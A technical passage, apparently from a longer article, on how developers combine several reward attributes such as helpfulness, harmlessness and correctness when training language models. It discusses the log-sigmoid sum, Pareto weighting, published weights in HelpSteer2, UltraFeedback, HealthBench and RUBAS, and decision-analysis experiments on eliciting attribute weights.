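P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r_ref is the score of the reference response. Both r and r_ref include the arbitrary constant for the prompt, so it cancels.

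The next step is to say what the trained model should do. Wang and colleagues want the new probability of each response to be its old probability multiplied by P(good on all)^(1/β), and then rescaled. When β is 1, this is the distribution one would get by sampling from the starting model and keeping only responses that a judge finds good on every attribute. Ideal training multiplies old probabilities by e^(R/β), so it reaches this target if the reward is:

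R = log P(good on all)

Separate reward models supply only the probability for each attribute. To combine them, Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one attribute is independent of the judgements on the others. The joint probability is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

R = log P₁(good) + log P₂(good) + … + log Pₙ(good)

This is the log-sigmoid sum, named after the sigmoid function that turns a score difference into a probability.

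In their example, one response does well on both attributes and another is excellent on one but mediocre on the other.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good on attribute A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Chance of being good on attribute B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of log-odds | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 |
| Chance of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.21 | −0.81 |

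The two responses have exactly equal sums of log-odds, because each pair of odds multiplies to 81 (9 × 9 and 9/11 × 99). Training on the raw sum would therefore leave the relative odds of the two responses unchanged. Ideal training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the odds of response 1 against response 2 by about 1.8 when β is 1, and by almost 400 when β is 0.1.

The independence assumption allows helpful responses to be more harmful on average. It rules out a link between judgements of a single response's helpfulness and harmlessness, which could arise if some judges are strict about everything. This hardly matters in the example, because whatever the link, the chance of being good on both attributes is between 0.8 and 0.9 for response 1 and between 0.44 and 0.45 for response 2. In closer cases, a link can change which response ranks higher. Under independence, a response with chances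 of 0.7 and 0.7 beats one with chances of 0.5 and 0.95, by 0.49 to 0.475. But the true joint chance for the response with 0.7 and 0.7 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

The log-sigmoid sum also changes how attributes trade off as scores rise. For each point of a small gain on an attribute, the sum rises by one minus the chance that the response is good on that attribute. For response 2, this rate is 0.55 on attribute A and 0.01 on attribute B, a ratio of 55 to 1. For response 1, the two rates are the same.

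Each term in the sum is at most zero, which limits how much a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. If a response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good on harmlessness, its total can't exceed −6.9, however helpful it is. But a low score isn't a veto, because the curve is almost a straight line far below the reference. When a response scores that low on two attributes, a one-point gain on one offsets about a one-point loss on the other. The formula is still a sum of one curve per attribute, so using it as a utility function requires additive independence.

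Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation for weights on the terms, and instead shift the balance between them by changing the reference responses. If the reference for helpfulness is easy to beat, that term soon approaches its maximum, and training concentrates on harmlessness. The developer still has to decide how much each attribute matters, but does so by setting the level that counts as good enough for each one.

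Judges can find it easier to say whether a response is good on one attribute, but the resulting score still reflects how much they agree rather than how much a difference matters. If every judge can see that one response is slightly more harmful than a refusal and that another is disastrous, both get a very low probability of being good on harmlessness. The judges' picks contain nothing that would make the second score much lower than the first.

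To test the formula, Wang and colleagues trained a small reward model (220 million parameters) for each attribute on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then used reinforcement learning on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both attributes. The log-sigmoid sum produced more successes than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. It also did better when they instead generated up to 191 responses and kept the one with the highest score.

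The test defined success as doing well on both attributes, which favoured a formula designed for that purpose. Someone willing to accept a little more harm for much more help might have preferred the weighted sum. Part of the gain also came from the flattening curve, which gave the language model less extra reward for reaching very high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. This mattered most when training had moved the language model far from its starting point.

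In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference value without a nonlinear transformation made no difference, and applying the transformation around zero for every prompt did worse than using raw scores. Both results are expected because the arbitrary constants leave the scores without a meaningful zero point, which matters for a nonlinear transformation but not for a linear one. Later training methods use other nonlinear transformations or normalise each reward before adding.

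### What linear weights can reach

A theorem from research on reinforcement learning with several objectives seems to justify the weighted sum. It applies to language models compared by their average score on each attribute. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model has a higher average on one attribute without a lower average on another. According to the theorem, every Pareto-optimal model maximises some weighted sum of the averages, so a developer who tries enough weights will find them all.

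The proof is geometric. If a developer uses one model for a random share of conversations and a second model for the rest, the resulting averages lie on the straight line between the two models' averages. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex. A Pareto-optimal point is on the edge of this set, so one can draw a line through it that has the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the weights for which the point is best.

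*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this holds for stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with certain probabilities, but not in general for deterministic ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three places. Two places each have plenty of a different mineral, and the third has a little of both. The owner may prefer the third because it serves clients with different interests, but there may be no mineral prices at which it earns the most.

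Choosing randomly between policies fills such gaps. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a mixture of deterministic policies, with no more policies than objectives, is optimal even when the goal is a non-linear function of the averages, provided that improving any objective always helps. The theorem seems to suit language models, which already generate their responses at random. A single network may not be able to represent every mixture, but the developer could randomly assign conversations to different networks.

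Even then, the weights may control the outcome poorly. If the only options are working instructions at (4,0) and a refusal at (0,4), equal weights make every mixture of the two equally good, and a tiny change in the weights makes one of the two options the best. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each average's shortfall from its ideal value by a weight and minimises the largest result. With an ideal of (4,4), equal weights lead to averages of (2,2), and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 lead to (3,1). The KL penalty also smooths the jump between extremes, because it counts heavily against extreme changes in probability.

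But the method allows a model that gives harmful instructions half the time and refuses the other half. The theorem has the same limitation, because both represent a model only by its averages.

### Utility of the averages or average utility

Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the two ways of applying a utility function lead to different results. In terms of chatbots, one chatbot produces a response that scores either (3,0) or (0,3) with equal probability, and another always produces a response that scores (1,1). The utility function multiplies the two scores, so a response that scores zero on either attribute has a utility of zero.

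| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Utility of the average scores | 2.25 | 1 |
| Average utility of the responses | 0 | 1 |

The first chatbot is better if the developer averages the scores and then applies the utility function. If the developer applies the function to each response and then averages the results, the second chatbot is better, because none of the first chatbot's responses has any value. Researchers call the first method scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns.

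The second chatbot also shows why the convexity theorem doesn't settle whether weights are enough. Its averages are lower than the first chatbot's on both attributes, so it isn't Pareto optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its total is 1 under any positive weights that sum to 1, but always producing whichever of (3,0) and (0,3) the weights favour gives at least 1.5. A developer who cares about individual responses could therefore try every weighting without finding the chatbot she wants.

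Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that the two criteria always agree when the utility function is linear. A developer who uses a weighted sum therefore doesn't have to choose between them, but also can't express a preference that depends on the difference between them.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) says that the right criterion depends on how people will use the policy. Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the average results when results add up for the same user over many uses, and the average utility when each use affects someone different. A patient who has a treatment once gains nothing from its good average results in other patients. Most chatbot conversations are like this, because a needless refusal to one person doesn't make up for harmful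 instructions to another. Running costs are different, since a company that pays for computing by the word cares about total length, not which responses were long.

Computing utility from average scores also conflicts with the independence axiom behind the theorem that a model's quality is an average reward. Under the product rule, a chatbot that always scores (1,1) beats one that always scores (3,0), by 1 to 0. Mixing each half and half with a chatbot that always scores (0,3) reverses the order, which the axiom forbids. The first mixture averages (0.5, 2), with a product of 1, and the second averages (1.5, 1.5), with a product of 2.25. A developer who accepts the axiom should therefore apply any non-linear formula to each response's scores before averaging.

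This is easy for single responses, because the reward model scores the finished response on each attribute, the formula turns the scores into one number, and standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of that number. It is harder over longer sequences. Many algorithms split a total into current and future rewards, and Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear utility of the total doesn't split this way.

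Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that a linear sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour, and they recommend non-linear utilities as a more accurate description of what people want. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to use such utilities with language models in *UC-MOA*. They apply a collection of non-linear functions, all increasing in every score, to the scores of each response from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. However, they train these functions to differ from one another rather than to match anyone's trade-offs. A user still has to state a weight for each attribute, and the system uses these weights to select one of the functions.

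Some goals need more than one criterion. Mertens and colleagues give the example of workers exposed to toxic substances, where a large dose in one day, the total over a month and the average over years can each do a different kind of damage. They argue that existing methods handle only one of these timescales at a time. A chatbot could face a similar problem if several responses in a conversation each look harmless but together give working instructions for something harmful. A reward that scores each response separately and adds the results would not reflect this, whatever weights or curves it uses.

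## How published reward systems choose attributes and weights

The weights in the examples so far were invented, but developers of real systems have published their attributes and weights in papers and model cards. Before choosing attributes, a decision analyst would ask which objectives those attributes are meant to measure.

### Ends, means and attributes

*Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes two ways to build an objectives hierarchy. In the top-down approach, the analyst starts with a general objective and asks how to achieve it. In the bottom-up approach, she starts with the options and asks which differences between them the client cares about. Value-focused thinking, which Keeney set out in a 1992 book, is mostly top-down.

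The answers to both kinds of question include means as well as ends. To separate them, the analyst asks why each objective matters. Suppose a client wants a flat near a station because it shortens her commute, and she wants a short commute because it leaves more time at home. She values time at home for its own sake, so it belongs in the hierarchy, and the analyst can use minutes of commuting as its attribute. If the analyst also scored distance to the station, a flat closer to the station would gain points twice for the same benefit.

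Clients also forget relevant objectives. Morton and Fasolo cite experiments in which people listed only about half of the objectives they recognised as relevant when they saw a full list. Many analysts therefore use checklists as prompts.

The dataset HelpSteer2 makes a good exercise. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An analyst might arrange the five like this:

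- A good response (helpfulness)
  - The reader gets what she needs
    - The content is accurate and complete (correctness)
    - She can follow it (coherence, and complexity that suits her)
  - She doesn't waste time reading it (verbosity that suits the question)

Helpfulness goes at the top because the annotation guidelines describe it as an "overall quality rating". The other four attributes are parts of helpfulness or means to it. For example, people don't want complex language for its own sake. The complexity scale runs from words a child would understand to the professional language of a lawyer or doctor, and the best level depends on the reader. The best level of verbosity also depends on the reader, but its scores are harder to interpret because the guidelines let a response earn a 4 through either repetition or rich detail.

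A developer who adds up all five scores therefore counts correctness once directly and again through helpfulness. The two ratings are strongly correlated (0.943). We can't tell from the correlation alone whether correctness really determines how helpful most responses are, or whether annotators first form an overall impression and then rate everything to match it, a habit that Morton and Fasolo report from other multi-criteria assessments.

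### Helpful, honest and harmless

The best-known list of attributes came without weights. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers chose these criteria because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. A follow-up paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), calls the definition pragmatic.

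Askell and colleagues expected the three criteria to conflict and wrote that the best behaviour would be a compromise between them. They also wrote that what counts as harmful, and how harmful it is, varies with the person, culture, request and place. If they are right, a single weight on harmlessness is unlikely to suit everyone unless the harmlessness scores already account for those differences.

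The list also mixes ends with possible means. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that honesty in a chatbot may matter only because it makes the chatbot more helpful and prevents serious harms. On that view, a separate weight for honesty counts those benefits twice. Someone who objects to being deceived even when it does no harm would want the separate weight. An analyst can't settle this for her client, but she can ask whether the client would object to a harmless lie.

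### Equal weights in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 rate about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They split overall quality into these four aspects to make the rating task less ambiguous. They then averaged the four scores into a single reward, giving each a weight of one quarter.

Equal weights can count the same error several times because the aspects overlap. Cui and colleagues describe a helpful response as useful and correct, so a factual error can lower both truthfulness and helpfulness. It can also lower honesty if the response sounds sure of itself. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a later project that uses almost the same rating prompts, has the judge check whether a response's confidence fits its correctness. If a confident error lowers each of these three scores by 2 points,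 the average across the four aspects falls by 1.5. Ignoring a formatting instruction might lower only one score by 2 points, which would reduce the average by 0.5.

The error counts three times as much because the definitions overlap, and nobody had to state that ratio. Many people would agree that the error is worse, and perhaps three times worse. The list has no aspect for harm, and Cui and colleagues say that they did not deliberately include safety-related conversations. Such choices can spread when another project reuses both the prompts and the list, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* did.

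Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores for separate aspects, averaged together, with a single overall score from GPT-4. They trained one reward model on each kind of score, plus some human preference data, and tested both on four sets of human preferences. The model trained on averaged scores picked the preferred response 71.0% of the time, against 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. GPT-4 had rated four responses side by side for the separate aspects but one at a time for the overall score, which could explain the gap. Every average used equal weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether other weights would have done better.

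### HelpSteer2 and a search for the best weights

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset takes most of its rating guidelines from the company's earlier HelpSteer dataset. It contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses, with at least three rating each one.

To make the ratings consistent, Wang, Dong and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each sample that agreed best, and dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations. This probably removed many careless ratings, but it may also have removed ratings from people who weighed the attributes differently from the majority. The researchers acknowledge that some disagreement reflects personal preference. Cleaning a dataset this way will make people's trade-offs look more alike than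 they are.

They trained two reward models on the data, with 340 billion and 70 billion parameters, and each predicts all five ratings. For users who want a single number from the larger model, NVIDIA recommends a weighted sum in the model card. The weights for both models are listed below, with those the researchers used when they trained language models with the smaller one.

| Attribute | 340B model, recommended | 70B model, for evaluation | 70B model, for training |
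|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues found the evaluation weights through "a search for optimal weights". They report these weights in their evaluation on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and a reward model passes if it scores the chosen response higher. The researchers say they picked the training weights because these best separated chosen from rejected responses on the same benchmark.

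If the weights were tuned on the tasks used for the final test, the reported accuracy of 92.0% for the larger model is slightly inflated, though probably not by much, since there are only five weights and almost 3,000 tasks. It matters more that the weights depend on choices made by the benchmark's builders. RewardBench's overall score gives a quarter each to ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning, which includes mathematics and code. A different mix of tasks could have produced different weights from the same ratings.

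The two models also need different weights. Relative to correctness, helpfulness counts twice as much in the smaller model (a weight ratio of 0.81, against 0.41 in the larger one). The annotators' trade-offs can't explain the difference, because both models learned from the same ratings by the same people. The weights probably differ because the search compensates for each model's errors, and because shifting weight between two attributes with a correlation of 0.943 has little effect on the ranking.

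The negative weight on verbosity can be defended, even though verbosity has a slight positive correlation (0.06) with helpfulness in the ratings. The correctness score includes completeness, so a long response already gets credit for covering more. When correctness is held fixed, extra words mostly take up the reader's time.

In an example from the annotation guidelines, the prompt asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence with the same content gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. With NVIDIA's weights, "No" totals 6.00 and the full sentence totals 5.51. The sentence loses 0.30 for being less helpful, presumably because it is wordier than the question required, and 0.66 for verbosity, but gains 0.47 for slightly more complex language.

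That last term has odd consequences. Suppose two explanations are equally helpful, coherent and long. One is fully correct and uses words a child could understand. The other reads as if an expert wrote it but mixes correct and incorrect information, which the guidelines rate as 2 for correctness. The half-correct explanation scores 0.40 higher. An annotator would usually mark it down on helpfulness too, and with 2 points less there it would score lower than the correct one, but only by 0.20. An analyst would show her client this pair before accepting the weights.

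A straight line is also the wrong shape for verbosity. With a negative weight, the shortest response always scores highest if the other scores stay the same. But when Wang, Dong and colleagues used another training method, in which the developer asks the language model for particular attribute levels, they set both verbosity and complexity to 2 because this gave better responses than setting both to 4. An analyst would probably draw a curve that peaks somewhere in the middle instead.

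Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe, but the reward models don't predict this mark, so the weighted sum leaves it out. One example in the guidelines, a response that blames eczema on a tainted soul, fails the safety check. It scores 2.29, against 5.52 for a list of ordinary treatments, because it is also wrong and unhelpful. A dangerous response that did what the user asked might not score badly.

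### Physicians' points in HealthBench

Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, which tests their own company's medical assistant. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, adds up their points and divides by the total of the rubric's positive points.

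In one conversation, a user describes a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The criteria are:

- The response says to call for help within its first two sentences (+10).
- It fails to direct the user to call for emergency help (−10).
- It mentions giving fluids (+7).
- It gives a specific dose for replacing the clotting factor (+8).

The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call for help, so it got −3 out of 25.

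The first two criteria together form a curve for one attribute, calling for help, with three levels, so they don't double count it. A response that meets both the fluid and the dose criteria scores 1 if it says to call for help at once, 0.6 if it does so only at the end, and 0.2 if it never does. The difference between the best and worst levels is 20 points, even though no single criterion is worth more than 10.

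Such omissions don't always lower the score so much. In another of the paper's examples, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is running short of oxygen. The rubric gives 5 points for an early and clear emergency referral, and 5 for a relevant response that doesn't ask for unnecessary information. The assistant left out the referral and still scored 0.5. The weights in HealthBench vary by conversation, and a physician may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently. But 5 points can affect the score more in one rubric than in another, because the score also depends on how many other points are available.

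How a system handles negative totals also affects the trade-off. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to 0, so a dangerous response scores no lower than a useless one. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets individual scores go below 0 and applies the lower limit of 0 only to the average over all conversations. For one perfect response and one that scores −0.5, the first method gives an average of 0.5 and the second gives 0.25.

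### Weights by type of task in RUBAS

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents, language models that act through tools such as web search or file management. Its reward has four attributes: whether the agent uses tools safely, whether it passes safe inputs to them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it is helpful. GPT-5.1 writes the detailed criteria for each task, and code checks nearly all of them. Each attribute score runs from −1 to 1. The weights depend on whether the task is harmful, sensitive (legitimate, but risky if done badly) or benign.

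| Attribute | Weight on harmful tasks | Weight on sensitive tasks | Weight on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe tool inputs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Safe final response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Conditional additive independence would justify this arrangement, which uses one weighted sum for each group of prompts. Helpfulness adds nothing to the score on a harmful task, so better nerve agent instructions don't raise it. Someone has to sort the tasks first, which was easy here because the researchers generated each task to fit a type.

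The mix of training tasks also affects how much each attribute counts overall. Helpfulness has no weight in the 2,000 harmful tasks, which make up 85% of the 2,353 tasks.

RUBAS also has criteria that it calls non-negotiable. Breaking one gives the whole attribute a penalty score, regardless of the attribute's other criteria, but high scores on other attributes can still compensate. For example, if the penalty is −1, an agent that breaks a non-negotiable tool-use criterion on a sensitive task but does everything else perfectly still gets a total of 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1.

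Loye and colleagues say they selected the weights through an ablation study, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time. The study compared rule-of-thumb weights with weights that a language model generated for each task. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the rule-of-thumb weights, while usefulness scores ranged from 1.0 point lower to 0.8 points higher. These results support fixing the weights in advance, but the weight of 3.0 for tool use remains a rule of thumb because the study didn't test 2.0 or 4.0.

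They also removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute for tool inputs raised measured safety by 6.2 points and lowered usefulness by 3.8. The attribute was intended to promote safety but had apparently lowered the safety score, so a developer can't assume that raising an attribute's weight will increase the quality it is named after.

### What an analyst would ask for

| System | Who chose the attributes | Source of the weights | Do the weights vary by prompt? |
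|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, honest, harmless | Researchers | None given | – |
| UltraFeedback | Researchers | Plain average | No |
| HelpSteer2 models | Researchers, following an earlier dataset | Search for optimal weights | No |
| HealthBench | Physicians, for each conversation | Points in the rubric | Yes |
| RUBAS | Researchers | Rule of thumb, kept after an ablation | By type of task |

A decision analyst would elicit swing weights from the person whose preferences count. The physicians' points come closest to that. A criterion that a response either meets or misses has only two levels, so its points can serve as a swing weight without further definition of the range. The physicians may not have thought in those terms. Someone who gives 10 points to calling for help, 7 to fluids and 8 to the dose may only mean that all three are important and that the first is the most important. Taken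 literally, though, the points make fluids and dose together worth one and a half times as much as moving the call for help from the end of the response to the beginning.

Searching for weights on a benchmark uses real choices between responses, unlike taking an average or using a rule of thumb. But the search finds the weights that best predict those choices from a particular model's scores, and the HelpSteer2 weights show that the result can change when only the model changes.

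The published weights could still be right, since equal weights might suit most users and a rule of thumb might come from long experience. But the documents only record what developers did, so we can't tell from them whether the weights match the trade-offs of any annotator, physician or user. Analysts check weights by showing people the rankings their own answers produce. Morton and Fasolo report that managers who scored investment projects often rejected the resulting order because it seemed to favour small projects too much. A developer could run the same check by asking users whether they prefer the half-correct expert explanation or the correct simple one.

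## Experiments on how people and language models set weights

Decision analysts get weights by asking people questions, and the wording can change the weights a lot. Their three main methods are importance ratings, swing weighting and the trade-off method.

### Three ways to ask

Suppose a chatbot user values each point of correctness at 8 and each point of brevity at 2, with both scored from 0 to 4. She is choosing among several responses whose correctness scores range from 3.4 to 3.8 and whose brevity scores range from 0 to 4.

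For an importance rating, an analyst asks a person how important each attribute is, for instance by having them divide 100 points between the attributes. Someone who values a one-point increase in correctness four times as much as a one-point increase in brevity would probably give 80 points to correctness and 20 to brevity.

Swing weighting takes longer:

1. The analyst asks her to imagine a response with the worst level in the range on every attribute, which here means 3.4 for correctness and 0 for brevity.
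2. She chooses the attribute that she would most like to move to its best level, and that move gets 100 points.
3. She chooses the next most valuable move and gives it fewer points, in proportion to its value, until she has covered every attribute.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total.

Moving brevity from 0 to 4 is worth 4 × 2 = 8 to her, and moving correctness from 3.4 to 3.8 is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. She therefore gives brevity 100 points and correctness 40, so the weights are 0.71 and 0.29.

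In the trade-off method, also called the indifference method, she doesn't have to put a number on importance. The analyst describes two responses that differ on only two attributes and adjusts one level until she likes them equally. For example, one response scores 3.8 on correctness and 0 on brevity, and the other scores 3.4 on correctness. The analyst raises the second response's brevity until she is indifferent, which happens at 1.6 because 1.6 × 2 = 3.2. If value rises linearly with brevity, 1.6 is 40% of the way from worst to best. The weight on correctness is then 40% of the weight on brevity, which again gives weights of 0.29 and 0.71.

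With n attributes, n − 1 answers of this kind determine all the weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) note in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* that the analyst must already know the value curve for each attribute. The other two methods don't require this.

### Local and global scales

The swing weights give correctness less than a third of the total, although the user cares more about each point of it. These weights are correct for scores that the analyst has rescaled so that the worst candidate on each attribute gets 0 and the best gets 1. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) calls this a local scale, because its endpoints come from the options being compared. A global scale takes its endpoints from elsewhere, such as the best and worst levels that the person has experienced or can imagine.

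Take candidate A, with 3.8 for correctness and 0 for brevity, and candidate B, with 3.4 and 4.

| Scale and weights (correctness, brevity) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, 8 and 2 per point | 30.4 | 35.2 |
| Local scale, swing weights 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Global scale from 0 to 4, importance ratings 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Local scale, importance ratings 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

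The wrong response wins only in the last row. The local scale makes a 0.4-point gap in correctness as large as a 4-point gap in brevity, and the importance ratings don't correct for this.

A reward model that scores every response from 0 to 4 under the same guidelines uses a global scale, so a developer can keep the weights of 8 and 2 for any set of candidates. Some training methods normalise each attribute's scores within a set of responses, which creates a local scale, so the same weights represent a different trade-off in each set.

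On a global scale, the weights in an additive formula measure swings between the global endpoints, so the person who states the weights still needs to think about a range. Monat recommends importance ratings for global scales and suspects that swing weights would take the range into account twice. He is right if the swings run between the options at hand, but not if they run between the global endpoints. An importance rating gives the same weights as the global swings only if the person has those endpoints in mind.

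### Experiments that change the range

On a local scale, an attribute's weight should change with the range of the candidates' scores on it. If the candidates' brevity scores ran only from 0 to 2, the swing in brevity would be worth 4 instead of 8, and brevity's weight should drop from 0.71 to 0.56.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied attribute ranges and found that people adjust their weights less than the theory requires. This was true both when people stated ratios between weights directly and when the researchers estimated the weights by regression, but the error was larger for direct ratios. They measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat gives their values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. He also cites a later study by Gedenk and Sattler that had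 almost the same spread and the same mean.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments that compared importance ratings, swing weights and trade-off weights. Importance ratings hardly responded to the range, with an index of 0.12 according to Monat. Swing weights reached 0.62 and trade-off weights 0.63 to 0.78, which was much better but still too low. Fischer attributed the difference to people taking more account of the range when a question makes them compare changes on one attribute with changes on another. But the trade-off method also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other methods did, and it isn't obvious which weight was correct.

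Most of the other experiments that Monat collects had similar results. In 1976, Levin, Kim and Corry asked students to judge performance from mid-term and final exam grades, and the weights didn't change when the range of grades did. In 1984, Stewart and Ely used swing weighting on pollution controls and still found large departures from the theory. The main exception is a study by Goldstein in which graduate students changed their weights for apartments when the range of rents changed, although he didn't test whether they changed them by the right amount.

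A small adjustment to the weights may not be enough. Monat describes a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. An Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is the best of the three on everything but price. On a local scale from 0 to 10 with unadjusted weights, the Cavalier scores 7.0 and the Accord 3.0 (the article misprints this as 0.3), because the $200 saving outweighs the Accord's advantages on the other three attributes.

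To correct the weights, Monat multiplies each one by the share of the attribute's global range that the three cars cover. Their prices cover $200 of an $8,000 range, or 2.5%. After he rescales the weights to add up to 1, price has a weight of 0.18 and the Accord wins easily. But if the buyer adjusts only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weights (an index of 0.62), price still has a weight of 0.51, and the Cavalier wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

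Monat built this example to make the error matter, by giving a heavy weight to an attribute on which the options barely differ. He accepts that in many decisions a low index doesn't change the result. But a chatbot could easily produce a case like Monat's example, because a well-trained model may write ten responses that are all nearly harmless, and most developers would weight harmlessness heavily.

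### Whether people have a plausible range in mind

These low figures may not be errors. Someone who says that correctness is four times as important as brevity may be thinking of the differences she usually encounters, in which case she has no reason to change her answer when an experimenter removes a few options from a list. Pöyhönen (1998) observes in the thesis *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that people are willing to answer questions about importance in general, which suggests that they have some interpretation of their own.

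An experiment by Beattie and Baron, which Monat also describes, fits this reply. In five of their six experiments, weights didn't change with the range. The sixth used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, so people had no experience to draw on, and the weights changed substantially with the range. But Monat also cites a study by Yeung and Soman in which people responded more to the range when the attribute was easier to evaluate. One would expect the reverse if familiarity with an attribute kept its weight stable.

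If the reply is right, importance ratings are usable only with a scale that matches the range the person had in mind. Von Nitzsch and Weber looked at weights based on people's intuitive ranges and did not find them better than weights based on ranges the researchers supplied. Monat objects that von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the endpoints of a global scale.

He asked 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute for those endpoints. They named an excellent and a terrible price and fuel economy for a family car, then rated the importance of four attributes. They also gave swing weights for three cars whose prices were within $200 of each other. With importance ratings on global scales, the formula ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier for everyone. With swing weights on local scales, it ranked the Accord first for 41 people and the Cavalier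 above the Saturn for 6. Two thirds of the participants preferred giving importance ratings, and many called them more intuitive.

Monat treats the Saturn's win over the Cavalier as the correct result, but the participants' judgements didn't establish this. The Saturn cost $100 more, got one more mile per gallon and scored one point higher on style, so someone could reasonably prefer the Cavalier to save $100. Monat also chose cars with nearly equal prices because he expected local scales to fail in that case. In a similar experiment with electric guitars, where few people gave price a high swing weight, the two methods did about equally well.

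The endpoints people chose may be the most useful result for developers. The worst price they named ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the best from $10,000 to $22,000. One person's scale could therefore cover $8,000 and another's $40,000. If the two gave price the same weight and agreed about everything else, a saving of $1,000 would be worth five times as much to the first person. Two annotators who both give harmlessness half the weight could differ as much in how they value the same improvement, if one thinks of the worst output as a rude remark and the other as help with weapons.

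### Five methods on the same decision

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared five methods of weighting attributes in an internet experiment with 407 people, most of them students. The methods were direct rating, swing weighting, the trade-off method, the analytic hierarchy process, and SMART, in which the least important attribute gets 10 points and the others get more. Each person named three jobs that were realistic options for them, chose two to five attributes such as salary, and weighted the attributes with all five methods in random order.

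In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person compares attributes two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). If she rates correctness as 3 times as important as completeness, and completeness as 3 times as important as tone, then correctness should be 9 times as important as tone. The weights in that case are 0.69 for correctness, 0.23 for completeness and 0.08 for tone.

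People's answers are rarely this consistent. If she says 5 instead of 9, no set of weights can match all three answers. The analyst puts the ratios in a matrix and takes its principal eigenvector as a compromise, which gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. A consistency ratio measures how much the answers contradict one another. According to Pöyhönen, the questions usually don't mention ranges.

The table shows the average ratio between the weights of the two most important attributes. Each entry covers the groups that used the method.

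| Method | Ratio of first weight to second |
|---|---|
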